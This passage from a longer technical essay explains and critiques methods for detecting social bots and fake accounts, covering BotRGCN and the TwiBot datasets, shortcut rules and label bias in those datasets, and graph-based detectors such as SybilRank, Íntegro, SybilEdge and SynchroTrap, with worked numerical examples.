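| Accounts | about 229,600 | 1,000,000 |
| Labelled human | 5,237 | 860,057 |
| Labelled bot | 6,589 | 139,943 |
| Tweets | 33.5 million | 88.2 million |
| Types of node | users, tweets | users, tweets, lists, hashtags |
| Types of relation | 3 (following, follower, posting) | 14 (also liking, retweeting, replying, mentioning, list membership and others) |
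| Source of labels | paid annotators, the verified badge, the research team | 1,000 hand labels extended by rules and classifiers |

### How BotRGCN classifies an account

*BotRGCN* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2021) first turns each account into a vector, a list of numbers. RoBERTa, a language model, converts the profile description into one vector and the tweets into another, averaged over all the tweets. Numerical facts such as the number of followers and the account's age form a third vector. Eleven yes/no facts, including whether the account is verified and whether it still has the default profile picture, form a fourth. The program joins the four vectors and passes them through a layer of adjustable weights to produce the account's starting vector, x.

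The network then updates every account's vector with information from its neighbours. It treats "accounts that i follows" and "accounts that follow i" as separate relations. Within each relation it averages the neighbours' vectors, multiplies the average by a matrix of weights that belongs to that relation, and adds the results to a weighted copy of the account's own vector:

x_i(new) = Θ_self · x_i + Σ_r Θ_r · (average of x_j over all j in N_r(i))

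N_r(i) is the set of i's neighbours under relation r, and each Θ is a matrix that the network learns.

Suppose that each vector is a single number, with positive values meaning "bot-like". Account A starts at −0.2, slightly human-like. It follows two accounts with values of 0.6 and −0.4, which average 0.1, and has three followers with values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, which average 0.8. If the weights are 1 for the account itself, 0.5 for accounts it follows and 1 for its followers, the new value is

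1 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.65.

The standard formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns −0.2 into a 45% probability that A is a bot and 0.65 into 66%. Scored by itself, A was slightly more likely to be human, but including its followers raised the estimate.

The first round updated every account using its neighbours, so a second round brings in information from neighbours' neighbours. If the accounts A follows now average −0.2 and its followers average 1.0, then with the same weights A moves to 0.65 − 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.55, or 82%. BotRGCN stops after two rounds and converts the final vector into a probability. During training, the program adjusts all the weights to bring these probabilities closer to the labels. Unlabelled accounts are left out of this comparison, but their vectors still enter the averages.

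Separate weights for followers and followed accounts are useful because an operator can make a bot follow any number of respectable accounts but has less control over who follows it back. However, this weighting also raises the bot score of a real person whom many bots follow.

### Scores with and without the links

Papers on these datasets usually report accuracy and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

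F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If precision and recall are both 60%, F1 is 0.60. Like accuracy, F1 depends on the share of accounts that are bots. About 56% of the labelled accounts in TwiBot-20 are bots, so a program that called every account a bot would be 56% accurate and have an F1 of 0.72.

Feng and colleagues removed the graph component from six detectors to measure what the links contribute. Accuracy on TwiBot-20 fell from 85.7% to 82.6% for BotRGCN and from 86.6% to 82.6% for RGT, a later network from the same group. *Heterogeneity-aware Twitter Bot Detection with Relational Graph Transformers* (2021) introduced RGT, which also learns how much attention to pay to each neighbour. Without the graph, one older method's accuracy on TwiBot-20 rose from 59.9% to 61.8%, and another's rose by 0.2 points on TwiBot-22. Feng and colleagues' own results contradict their statement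 that all six detectors got worse.

Two detectors from 2026 do only slightly better. *RABot* (2026) balances the classes and learns which links to ignore. In *CSC*, Qian, Zhao and Niu (2026) combine separate scores for links, text, profile and behaviour.

| Detector | TwiBot-20 accuracy | TwiBot-20 F1 | TwiBot-22 accuracy | TwiBot-22 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotRGCN without links | 82.6% | 0.838 | 75.4% | 0.412 |
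| BotRGCN | 85.7% | 0.873 | 79.7% | 0.575 |
| RGT | 86.6% | 0.880 | 76.5% | 0.429 |
| CSC | 86.7% | 0.883 | 72.5% | 0.596 |
| RABot | 87.9% | 0.884 | – | – |

In October 2026, *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration* still cited BotRGCN's accuracy of 79.7% and F1 of 0.575 as a reference point for TwiBot-22. An F1 that low would be a poor basis for suspending accounts. If precision and recall were equal, about four in ten flagged accounts would belong to people, and the detector would miss about four in ten bots.

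Results on TwiBot-22 also vary with who runs the test. *BotUmc* (2025) reports an accuracy of 81.9% for RGT, higher than in the table, but an F1 of only 0.239, so in that run RGT missed most of the bots or most of the accounts it flagged were real users. In Qian and colleagues' runs, BotRGCN had an F1 of 0.577 and LightGBM, which uses decision trees and no graph network, had 0.567. That one-point gap is far smaller than the 16 points BotRGCN lost when Feng and colleagues removed its links.

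The labels in TwiBot-22 may also exaggerate the benefit of links. Three of the seven classifiers that helped produce them were graph neural networks, including one of the type used in BotRGCN. A detector of that type may score well partly because it tends to classify accounts the same way as a classifier that helped produce the labels. TwiBot-20 does not have this problem, and links improve the accuracy of the two strongest networks there by three to four points.

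The gain may be modest partly because the crawls recorded few links between accounts. TwiBot-20 has about one follow link per account. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) describes TwiBot-20's links as relatively sparse and adds artificial ones between accounts two steps apart. In TwiBot-22, nine tenths of the 170 million edges connect tweets to their authors or to hashtags. The follow network used in *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* (2025) contains only 693,761 of TwiBot-22's million accounts and 58% of its bots. A graph neural network that relies on follow links has no neighbours to average for an isolated account. Links might help more with complete data, which only the platform has.

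Links also help detect bots that disguise themselves with human-like text, which language models make easy to produce. Ordinary test scores don't capture this advantage. When Qian and colleagues replaced some bots' tweets with matched human text, the text-based part of their detector became much worse, while the link-based part stayed stable.

### A single question does nearly as well

Walsh reports in *Study finds bot detection software isn't as accurate as it seems* that Hays and colleagues originally wanted to study the spread of harmful information and first needed to separate bots from people. An off-the-shelf model classified their first dataset with 99% accuracy. "We assumed we'd done something wrong," said Zachary Schutzman, one of the researchers. The team then trained small decision trees, at most four questions deep, on each of the popular datasets.

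On TwiBot-20, a rule that classifies every verified account as human and every unverified account as a bot is 82% accurate. That is within five percentage points of RGT, the best model found in the literature, and about the same as BotRGCN without its links. No verified account in TwiBot-20 is labelled a bot, so the rule identifies every account labelled as one. Its balanced accuracy, 0.80, is the average of this perfect recall and the share of humans it classifies correctly, so about 60% of the accounts labelled human must be verified.

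The crawl started from famous accounts, and verified users probably often follow one another. Annotators also never reviewed the verified accounts, so the researchers could not discard any of them as disputed. In TwiBot-22, fewer than one account in ten has a badge, so the rule of flagging every account without one as a bot would flag at least 88% of the humans.

More complex detectors can use this shortcut too. The badge is one of BotRGCN's eleven yes/no inputs, and removing those inputs reduced its performance more than removing any other group of inputs, although Feng and colleagues did not isolate the badge's effect. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* used another Twitter collection with a similar imbalance, in which 46% of the humans and 1% of the bots were verified, and a model that used only account metadata reached a ROC-AUC of 0.977. X has since begun to sell verification,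 so a detector that learned to associate the badge with humans would now be more likely to misclassify bots whose operators pay for it.

The "earthquake" rule, which separates bots from humans in the cresci-2017 dataset with 98% accuracy, has a similar origin. *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) introduced the dataset, whose human accounts were supposedly a random sample of Twitter users who had shown they were human by answering a question. Hays and colleagues looked up several of these accounts and found that each had tweeted the word "earthquake" and then received a reply from an automated account asking about the situation. The dataset had reused people who answered such questions for the earlier disaster project, so the rule detects how an account was recruited. On any other sample of Twitter users, it would label nearly everyone a bot, because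 few people tweet about earthquakes.

In a collection from 2011, an account's creation date was one of the most useful clues. The researchers had caught spammers with decoy accounts over about eight months, and Twitter probably suspended spammers quickly, so most of those they caught were new. Across the datasets with a published result to compare, the small trees fell more than ten points short of the best accuracy only once, on a dataset where the bots' labels depended on the timing of their retweets, which the trees could not use.

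If simple rules worked because bots are simple, a detector trained on some collections should also work on others. When Hays and colleagues left TwiBot-20 out of training, their detector's balanced accuracy was 0.78 on the other collections but 0.55 on TwiBot-20, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. The detector was a random forest that used only four counts (followers, accounts followed, tweets and list memberships), so the result does not directly show how a graph network would transfer, though they think a more powerful model would be unlikely to do much better. Feng and colleagues tested graph networks on unfamiliar accounts by dividing TwiBot-22 into ten communities, training on one and testing on another. BotRGCN did best on average. But all ten communities were labeled by the same procedure, so a network could learn quirks of that procedure in one community and benefit from them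 in another.

The finding also casts doubt on the common explanation that detectors' scores fall because bots have evolved to evade them. Feng and colleagues drew that conclusion after Botometer correctly classified 96% of the accounts in cresci-2017 but only 56% of those in TwiBot-20, the same accuracy as calling every account a bot. Bots may have evolved, but scores also fall between datasets because of how researchers chose and labelled the accounts, and comparing two datasets can't separate the two causes.

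### Whether the labels are right

The 2022 paper criticises the labels of TwiBot-20 as noisy and contrasts the 90.5% accuracy of its own TwiBot-22 labels with an "80% accuracy standard" for the earlier dataset. The comparison is misleading because 80% was the score annotators had to reach on clear-cut questions, not the accuracy of the final labels. In a fairer test from the same paper, six researchers judged 500 random accounts from each dataset, with three votes on each account, and their verdicts agreed better with the TwiBot-22 labels. The 90.5% figure comes from only 200 accounts, which leaves a margin of error of about four points either way, and the labels were judged against the opinion of the group's own members. *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (2024), which also used a few labels to label a large collection, claims only that its labels are about as accurate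 as crowdsourced ones and warns that they may miss bots.

Feng and colleagues tested the labels of TwiBot-20 by checking whether the bots behaved as earlier research predicted. Most of the bots followed more accounts than they had followers, as expected, but contrary to the prediction, the bots had tweeted less than the humans. The researchers attributed this to modern bots tweeting in bursts and then going inactive. Another possibility is that some accounts labeled as bots were people who rarely tweeted, a group that Botometer often misclassified.

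Agreement between annotators is some evidence of label quality, but it varies. Hays and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which annotators agreed closely, whereas the volunteers who labelled accounts for Botometer agreed only 75% of the time. Annotators can also agree because they share a prejudice, such as the tendency to assume that accounts they disagree with are bots. Hays and colleagues cite two 2021 studies as evidence of this tendency, one by Wischnewski and colleagues and one by Yan and colleagues.

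Requiring four of five annotators to agree removes random mistakes much better than shared ones. If each annotator independently mistakes 20% of people for bots, at least four of the five will make that mistake about only 0.7% of people. If political dislike raises each annotator's error rate to 40% for supporters of some party, 8.7% of those supporters will be labeled as bots, about thirteen times the earlier rate. A detector trained on such labels would learn to associate the party's slogans with automation.

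Detectors also tend to fail on the same accounts. *Evi-VN* (2026) used the errors of other models to identify the hard accounts in TwiBot-20, then tested a model that had played no part in the selection, and repeated this for different models. Most of the tested models classified 93% to 99% of the easy accounts correctly but only 44% to 51% of the hard ones, which is no better than chance. Even a model that ignores links had trouble with the same accounts. Some of the labels may be wrong, but a real person with a bot-like profile would also mislead every model.

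### Who bears the errors

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of verified people and 25% of unverified people. Its false positive rate is 10.6% on a test set where 60% of the humans are verified, but close to 25% on a platform where hardly anyone is. New users are at particular risk of being wrongly flagged, and so are people who never change the default profile. In *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, 22% of the humans still had the default profile.

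*FATe of Bots* (Ng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on detection algorithms from 2015 to 2024 and found that many datasets came from X, centred on political events and consisted mainly of English posts. It argues that unbalanced data makes detectors disproportionately inaccurate for some languages, platforms and types of post. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's results with Botometer fit this, since it separated American politicians from English-language bots much better than German politicians from German bots.

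A person whom a platform wrongly classifies as a bot can lose their account. Ng and colleagues therefore recommend an easier appeal process, explanations of why an algorithm flagged an account, and more varied training data. They acknowledge that bot operators can use what such openness reveals about a detector to evade it.

### The dataset builders' reply

Cresci and colleagues, who include builders of cresci-2017 and Botometer, object that Hays and colleagues exaggerated the weaknesses of general detectors. They argue that the simple rules relied on features closely tied to how a dataset was created, such as the verified badge, and worked only on the dataset they were derived from. They consider it unfair to compare such a rule with a detector meant for all kinds of bots.

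The objection has some force for a general tool like Botometer, but much less for the best networks on TwiBot-20, which were also trained on that dataset. Hays and colleagues also say they don't recommend their rules for detecting bots. Like Hays and colleagues, Cresci and colleagues warn that a detector can exploit traces of how researchers collected the accounts and then fail on new ones.

For future datasets, Cresci and colleagues recommend that several independent annotators follow published criteria and a consistent definition of a bot. They prefer a scale of automation, which would accommodate hybrid accounts, to a yes/no label. Hays and colleagues ask dataset builders to explain how they chose and labelled accounts, and ask developers to train a simple, readable model alongside every complex one. If a model that uses only one question does almost as well as a neural network, something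 is probably wrong with the data.

Neither set of recommendations supplies a representative sample of bots. Schutzman told Walsh that only better access to the platforms' own data would stop researchers from searching hashtags and paying students to label the results. TwiBot-20 sent questions to disputed accounts, and a stricter check of a random sample of users could produce "human" labels that are hard to dispute. But the operators of hidden bots have no reason to take part, and many real people would ignore the request, so a failure to reply could not count as evidence of a bot.

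## SybilRank at Tuenti: finding fake accounts from friendship links

Graph neural networks learn from thousands of labelled bots and people. An older family of methods can work with only the friendship graph and about a hundred accounts known to be real. These methods rely on the rule, on sites such as Facebook, that both users must agree to a friendship. One operator can open a thousand accounts and link them all to each other, but can link them to a real user only if that user accepts a request.

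In *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012), Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, SybilRank, and tried it on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with 11 million users. SybilRank is designed to find Sybil accounts, whether or not they are automated.

### From random routes to a ranking

An attack edge is a link between a Sybil (fake) account and a real user's account. A random walk moves from an account to one of its friends at random, then to a random friend of that friend, and so on. If there are few attack edges, a short walk that starts at a real account will probably not cross one, so it will end at another real account.

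*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) first used this to defend peer-to-peer networks, which have no central operator to check anyone. John Douceur had shown that such networks cannot prevent Sybil attacks without special assumptions. In SybilGuard, a user accepts a stranger if a walk from each of them passes through the same point. The walks follow fixed rules, so two walks that cross the same link in the same direction stay together from then on. All the walks that enter through one attack edge therefore merge into a single path, which has room for only a limited number of fakes, however many lie behind that edge.

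SybilGuard's limit was still high, at nearly 2,000 accepted fakes per attack edge in a simulated network of a million users. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) reduced this to about 10 with a protocol that uses many short walks instead of one long one.

The operator of a social network can see the whole graph, so it can calculate where walks would end without simulating them. SybilRank starts by dividing a fixed amount of trust equally among some accounts known to be real, the seeds. In each step, every account splits all its trust equally among its friends and receives a share from each of them:

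new trust of v = sum, over all friends u of v, of (old trust of u ÷ number of u's friends)

SybilRank stops after about log n steps, where n is the number of accounts. For 11 million accounts, log n is about 23 in base 2. An account's trust is then proportional to the probability that a random walk of that length from a randomly chosen seed would end there. SybilRank divides each account's trust by its number of friends and sorts the accounts by the result.

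Suppose A, B and C are real accounts that are all friends with one another, and X, Y and Z are fakes that are also all friends. C has accepted a friend request from X. A is the only seed and starts with trust 1. In the first step, A gives half to B and half to C. In the second, B gives 0.25 each to A and C, and C, who has three friends, gives 0.17 each to A, B and X. A now has 0.42, C has 0.25, and B and X have 0.17 each. Dividing each account's trust by its number of friends gives 0.21 for A, 0.08 for B and C, 0.06 for X, and 0 for Y and Z, so every real account ranks above every fake. B and X have the same amount of trust, and X ranks lower only because it has three friends while B has two.

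A third step would leave the real accounts with scores between 0.08 and 0.15 and each fake with 0.03. The algorithm stops early because, after many more steps, all six would approach 0.07. Trust eventually spreads in proportion to an account's number of friends, whether or not the account is real.

The ranking gets worse quickly as attack edges are added. The table shows the scores after two steps when B also accepts Y, and then when A also accepts Z.

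| Attack edges | A | B | C | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C–X | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| C–X and B–Y | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| C–X, B–Y and A–Z | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 |

With two attack edges, X and Y rank equal to B and C, and with three they rank higher. In the three-edge graph, each account has two friends in its own triangle and one in the other, so the triangles differ only in which one contains the seed.

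Under this formula, an account's score (its trust divided by its number of friends) is always the average of its friends' scores one step earlier. After the first step, C had a score of 0.17 and X's two fake friends had 0, so X's score after the second step is their average, 0.06. A fake therefore ranks low if most of its friends are fakes that have received little trust, but its score will be close to a real user's if nearly all its friends are real.

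### The limit on undetected fakes

Cao and colleagues proved that if an attacker creates g attack edges, the number of fakes that rank above real users is at most O(g log n), meaning g log n times a constant that the theorem does not specify. The proof relies on the total amount of trust staying constant. When the process stops early, the fakes together hold less than their long-run share. In the toy graph with one attack edge, they have 19% of the trust after three steps and would have 50% in the long run. The attacker can concentrate this trust on a few fakes by arranging the links among them, but there is only enough to lift a limited number to the level of real users, and creating more fakes does not raise that limit.

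The theorem requires mutual friendships and a "fast-mixing" network of real accounts, in which the endpoint of a random walk of about log n steps barely depends on where it started. It also requires the attack edges to fall on real users at random. An operator who knows the seeds and befriends people close to them can evade detection more easily, and SybilRank's accuracy fell in simulations of such an attack.

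The SybilLimit paper reported that three large social networks were fast-mixing, but Alvisi, Clement and colleagues (2013), in *SoK*, cite later measurements that cast doubt on this. Real social graphs contain tight communities with few links between them, so real users in one community can be as poorly connected to a seed in another as a cluster of fakes is. SybilRank places seeds in many communities to address this. That worked well in simulations, but real users in a small group without a seed may still receive too little trust.

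Even when the conditions hold, the limit is useful only if attack edges are much rarer than fakes. If the unknown constant were 1, the limit on a network of Tuenti's size would allow about 23 fakes to outrank real users for each attack edge. If an operator won one real friend for every 23 fakes, the limit would therefore allow all of the fakes to outrank real users.

### Testing the ranking on 11 million users

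Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on Tuenti's August 2011 friendship graph, which had about 1.4 billion links. They first used a standard algorithm to find communities, then inspected about 100 accounts spread across them. The real accounts became the seeds from which SybilRank ranked millions of others through their friendships. The researchers set aside very recent accounts, since new users have few friends and would rank low. They also removed links from accounts with extremely many friends, because some of these were well-maintained fakes.

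They first inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts, and all were fake. They then divided the list into intervals of 50,000 accounts and inspected 100 random accounts from each. All 100 from the lowest interval were fake, as were about 90% of those sampled from the lowest 200,000 accounts. Above that, the share of sampled accounts that were fake dropped to about 50% and then to about 10%.

These samples are large enough to support the main result. Even with no real accounts found in a sample of 100, up to about 3% of the accounts in that interval, or 1,500, could belong to real people, but the sample of 2,000 accounts at the bottom of the list makes a large error there unlikely. The labels are more open to doubt because the paper does not mention hiding an account's rank from Tuenti's reviewers, who may be readier to call an account fake if they know it is near the bottom. The reviewers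 did have far more evidence than the volunteers who labelled accounts for Botometer. They compared profile photos with the stated age or address, read posts, examined the account's friends and looked at its activity and IP data.

The paper also leaves recall unknown. The researchers estimated the share of fakes on the whole network, but a confidentiality agreement kept them from publishing the figure. They acknowledge that fakes that have many real users as friends can rank high.

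At the time, Tuenti found fakes mostly through user reports. It received about 12,000 reports of abusive accounts and 4,000 reports of photos a day, and only about 5% of the accounts its 14 reviewers inspected were fake. At 350 accounts an hour, checking the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest would take about 570 hours and uncover some 180,000 fakes. Finding as many through reports would take about 10,300 hours. The comparison measures the saving in labour fairly well, but it doesn't mean that users were wrong 95% of the time, because they also report real people for bullying or posting offensive photos.

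The researchers ranked accounts for human review because they did not think any automatic yes-or-no classifier had an acceptable false positive rate. Real users react very badly when a platform suspends them by mistake. If Tuenti had deleted the lowest 200,000 accounts without review, it would have removed around 20,000 that its own reviewers would have kept. A ranking lets the company start where nearly every inspection finds a fake and stop when inspections find too few to justify the work. The company can also send suspicious accounts a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, which delays real users by a few seconds without suspending them.

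### The Renren fakes did not cluster

Tuenti suited the method well. New users needed an invitation, so each fake had at least one link to its inviter, and many fakes were densely linked to one another. Renren, a Chinese network with 220 million users, was open to anyone. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) examined about 660,000 fakes that Renren had banned and found a very different pattern.

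More than 70% of these fakes had no fake friends (80% elsewhere in the paper). Most of the others belonged to one connected group of 63,541 accounts. This group had 134,941 links among its members and 9.8 million to real users, or about four fake friends and 155 real ones per account. In every group of linked fakes, links to real users outnumbered links between fakes.

Even the links between fakes on Renren seem to have been accidental. They appeared at random points in an account's history, whereas an operator who wanted to make fakes look popular would have linked them to each other before approaching real users. The researchers found that three programs sold for running fake accounts sent requests to popular users. Successful fakes are also popular and accept almost every request, so the programs probably linked some fakes together without the operators noticing.

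The sample may slightly exaggerate the pattern. About 15% of the fakes came from the researchers' own detector, which looked for accounts whose friends were not friends with each other and so probably missed tight clusters. But Renren had caught the other 85% by other means, including user complaints, spam filters and IP addresses.

Alvisi and colleagues simulated a Renren-style attack on a Facebook graph and tested five detection methods, including SybilGuard and SybilLimit. All five did worse than guessing, with ROC-AUCs between 0.34 and 0.49. SybilRank was not among them, but its averaging rule leads to the same difficulty, because a fake account with 155 real friends and four fake ones gets about 97% of its score from real users.

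Cao and colleagues point out that SybilRank requires real users to make up a small share of each fake account's friends, but does not require the fakes to form clusters. The Renren fakes fail that condition far more clearly than they would if they had only avoided befriending one another.

### Who accepts a stranger

Fake accounts can befriend real users because some people accept nearly anyone. On Renren, real users accepted only 26% of requests from fakes, while they accepted 79% of those from ordinary users. But a program can send requests all day, and operators improved their chances with attractive photos. Women made up 77% of the fake profiles in a sample of 1,000, compared with 46.5% of Renren's users.

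Cao and Yang (2013), in *SybilFence*, bought 12 fake Facebook accounts that had 837 friends in total. An account with 50 to 100 friends cost between $2 and $6. To find out whether the friends were real people, they messaged all 174 friends of two of the accounts to say that the account was fake. Within 48 hours, 16 ended the friendship and six replied that they had accepted by mistake. These responses give a minimum number of real people, since others may have ignored the message, but they don't show that most of the friends were real.

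Each purchased account also had many unanswered friend requests. SybilFence, the researchers' modification of SybilRank, therefore reduces the weight of an account's links when others have rejected its requests. In simulations, this raised the ROC-AUC by 10% to 20%.

Renren's detector used rejections more directly. In a test on 1,000 fakes and 1,000 ordinary accounts, the researchers flagged an account if others accepted fewer than half its friend requests, it sent more than 20 requests in a given period, and few of its friends knew one another. This caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the ordinary accounts. After Renren deployed an adjustable version, complaints amounted to about 1.5% of bans, and 48% of the complaints came from operators of fake accounts trying to get them back. The researchers treat the complaint rate as an upper limit on false positives. This is too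 optimistic because some wrongly banned people will leave without complaining.

Banning accounts with low acceptance rates can make SybilRank more useful. Suppose that real users accept 10% of a fake's requests and the platform bans accounts with an acceptance rate below 50%. A fake that sends ten requests to real users gains one friend, so it needs other fakes to accept eight more requests to reach nine out of 18. To avoid the ban, its operator has to build the kind of cluster that SybilRank can find. Alvisi and colleagues recommend combining defences for this reason. However, the purchased Facebook accounts would have passed without help from other fakes, since their acceptance rate was above 50%.

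### Íntegro: predicting the victims

In *Íntegro*, Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues (2015) tried to identify "victims", their term for real users who accept friend requests from fakes. An operator can make a fake profile look convincing but can't control how victims behave, so a classifier for victims is harder to fool than one for fakes.

Íntegro trains a random forest on real users who have accepted or rejected requests from known fakes. It uses simple facts such as their number of friends and the time since they last updated their profile. The prediction is only moderately good, with a ROC-AUC of 0.70 on Facebook data and 0.76 on Tuenti data. Íntegro then gives each friendship a weight and runs SybilRank with trust flowing in proportion to the weights:

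weight = the smaller of 1 and 2 × (1 − p)

Here p is the higher of the two friends' probabilities of being a victim. A link keeps its full weight of 1 if p is 50% or less, but its weight falls to 0.1 if p is 95%. In the toy graph with one attack edge, X's trust after two steps would fall from 0.17 to about 0.01 if C were rated 95% likely to be a victim. The limit on undetected fakes now depends on the total weight of the attack edges instead of their number. However, C's links to A and B lose weight too, so real users connected to the rest of the network mainly through victims may also receive less trust.

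In February 2014 the researchers compared SybilRank and Íntegro on Tuenti's daily active users. Reviewers inspected 100 random accounts from each interval of 20,000 in the rankings. Of those sampled from the lowest-ranked 20,000, 95% were fake with Íntegro and 43% with SybilRank. Many of the fakes that SybilRank ranked higher had more than 300 friends, compared with an average of 254 for Tuenti users.

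SybilRank's result is much worse than the nearly 100% it achieved in 2011, and Boshmaf and colleagues explain why. The earlier test cut links from accounts with more than 800 friends and included many dormant accounts. Tuenti had also been using SybilRank since then, so the company may already have removed the fakes that were easiest to find. Both results can be correct for their own conditions, but the later one is a better guide to how SybilRank performs against active fakes that have made real friends.

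Neither algorithm is much use for new accounts. Among people who had joined Tuenti in the previous 30 days, 93% had 46 friends or fewer. To avoid false positives, the researchers excluded all accounts from that period, which gives a new fake account a month to send spam.

### SybilEdge: using each person's habits

Facebook needed to catch fakes sooner. Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg report in *Friend or Faux* (2020) that the company disabled 2.2 billion accounts in the first quarter of 2019, most of them within minutes of being created. Fakes that survived the first checks made up about 5% of monthly active users. The researchers' algorithm, SybilEdge, examines the friend requests an account sends in its first days and the replies it gets.

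SybilEdge learns from past requests how each existing user deals with fakes and real people. Some users receive an unusually large share of fakes' requests. Some accept real people and reject fakes, and others accept everyone. In simplified form, SybilEdge updates the odds that a new account is fake after each request by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (r_fake ÷ r_real) × (a_fake ÷ a_real)

The first ratio compares how likely fake and real users are to send this person a request. The second compares how likely this person is to give the observed reply to each kind of user.

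Suppose 5% of new accounts are fake, and a new account sends Ana a friend request. Fakes are twice as likely as real users to choose her, and she accepts 80% of requests from real users but only 10% of those from fakes. If she rejects the request, the odds that the account is fake rise from 5:95 by a factor of 2 × (90 ÷ 20), or 9, so the probability becomes 32%. A second rejection, from someone with the same rates as Ana, raises it to 81%. If Ana accepts instead, the probability falls to about 1%. For a user who accepts everyone, the ratio of acceptance rates is 1, so that user's acceptance doesn't make the sender look any more real, but SybilRank would count it as much as Ana's.

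Breuer and colleagues trained SybilEdge on three months of Facebook data and tested it offline on accounts created in the following week. For accounts that had sent more than 15 friend requests, the ROC-AUC was 0.91. Using only the replies, without the choice of recipients, gave 0.80. In a separate test in one country with about a million users, the best older method reached at most 0.77, and SybilRank tended to rank the most active new fakes above real users who had few friends. The comparison shows that SybilEdge is better suited to new accounts, but it puts SybilRank at a disadvantage because its developers had deliberately excluded such accounts.

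The test labels came from Facebook's other classifiers, applied after the accounts had been active for longer. The ROC-AUC therefore measures how well SybilEdge predicted these later labels, and any fakes the classifiers missed counted as real. When the researchers inspected the false positives among the more active accounts, they found many real people who had sent large numbers of unwanted requests. They consider flagging such people potentially desirable, which makes sense if the aim is to reduce spam, but these are still errors if the aim is to decide whether a real person is behind an account.

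### Follow-based platforms and later methods

SybilRank, Íntegro and SybilEdge depend on people accepting or rejecting friend requests. On X, an account can follow almost anyone without asking, so only follows from real users could count as a sign that an account is trusted. Counting only mutual follows would not reliably fix this, because many users follow back out of politeness or to gain followers.

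Boshmaf and colleagues also note that random walks generally settle into their long-run pattern much sooner on directed graphs than on undirected ones, so stopping early no longer separates the real accounts from the fakes. And in a directed graph, an account's long-run trust is not generally proportional to its number of links, so dividing by that number does not make accounts comparable.

Later methods for friendship graphs use more of the data a platform already has. SybilRank starts only from known real accounts, and *Structure-based Sybil Detection in Social Networks via Local Rule-based Propagation* (2018) identifies this as a limit on its accuracy. SybilSCAR uses known fakes as well and spreads both kinds of label through the graph. SybilFuse first scores accounts and links with classifiers, then spreads those scores. According to the review *The Art of Social Bots* (2019), SybilFuse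 outperformed SybilRank, SybilSCAR and Íntegro, even on fakes isolated from one another. This fits the findings from Renren, since an isolated fake can be recognisable from its behaviour even when its friendship links don't help.

*Interpreting Graph-based Sybil Detection Methods as Low-Pass Filtering* (2022) describes graph-based detection methods as low-pass filters, which in signal processing remove rapid changes and keep gradual ones. Averaging friends' scores does the same on a graph by reducing the differences between linked accounts. This helps when millions of accounts must be scored from a few known ones, but it also brings a fake account's score closer to the scores of the real people who accepted its friend requests.

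Yang and colleagues did find other evidence that the Renren fakes were under common control. Accounts with no friendship links to each other were promoting the same spam blogs, and their posts matched in content and timing.

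## SynchroTrap at Facebook: clustering accounts that act at the same time

The fake accounts on Renren rarely befriended one another, but operators find it harder to keep their accounts from acting together. Someone who sells Facebook likes has a limited number of computers and must deliver a certain number of likes by a certain date, so the seller's accounts tend to like the same pages within the same few hours, often from the same IP addresses. Qiang Cao, who had led the work on SybilRank, and colleagues at Duke University and Facebook used this pattern to build a detector called SynchroTrap. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes the system and its use at Facebook and Instagram.

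One group of 450 accounts uploaded spam photos advertising diet pills. Over a week, they posted from a handful of IP addresses and switched between them. In contrast, 450 randomly chosen ordinary users uploaded photos at scattered times from many addresses.

SynchroTrap looks for "malicious" accounts, which include fakes and real people's accounts that an attacker has hijacked. It doesn't try to determine whether software or a person performs each action.

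### From a log of actions to a cluster

SynchroTrap represents each action as an account, a time and an object that the attacker cannot easily vary. The object is the IP address for logins and photo uploads, and the page, app or followed account for page likes, app installations and Instagram follows. The system analyses each type of action separately, because an account that uploads spam photos at about the same time as others may do nothing else unusual.

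Two actions by different accounts match if they involve the same object and their times differ by no more than a set window, such as an hour. SynchroTrap then computes the Jaccard similarity of the two accounts, which is the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions:

similarity = matches ÷ (actions of A + actions of B − matches)

If two accounts each like ten pages in a week and eight of the likes match, their similarity is 8 ÷ (10 + 10 − 8) = 8/12, or 0.67. If only one like matches, their similarity is 1/19, or 0.05.

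For actions that people repeat, such as logins, the system can also compute the similarity on one IP address at a time, which helps detect hijacked accounts. Suppose an attacker logs in to two hijacked accounts ten times each from one address, and eight of the logins match, while the owners log in 20 times each from home. The overall similarity is 8/52, or 0.15, but the similarity on the attacker's address is 8/12, or 0.67.

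SynchroTrap links two accounts if their similarity exceeds a threshold, and treats every connected group as a cluster. An account therefore needs to resemble only one member of a cluster to join it. Suppose the window is an hour and three accounts like the same ten pages, A always at noon, B at 12:50 and C at 1:40. A and B have a similarity of 1, and so do B and C. A and C have no matches, but all three end up in one cluster.

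Facebook had more than 600 million daily users at the time, so comparing every pair would have taken about 180 quadrillion comparisons. SynchroTrap compares only accounts that share an object. It counts actions and matches for each day, adds up the counts, typically over a week, and then calculates similarity from the totals. Accounts that match on one evening but act separately afterwards will have a low similarity score by the end of the week.

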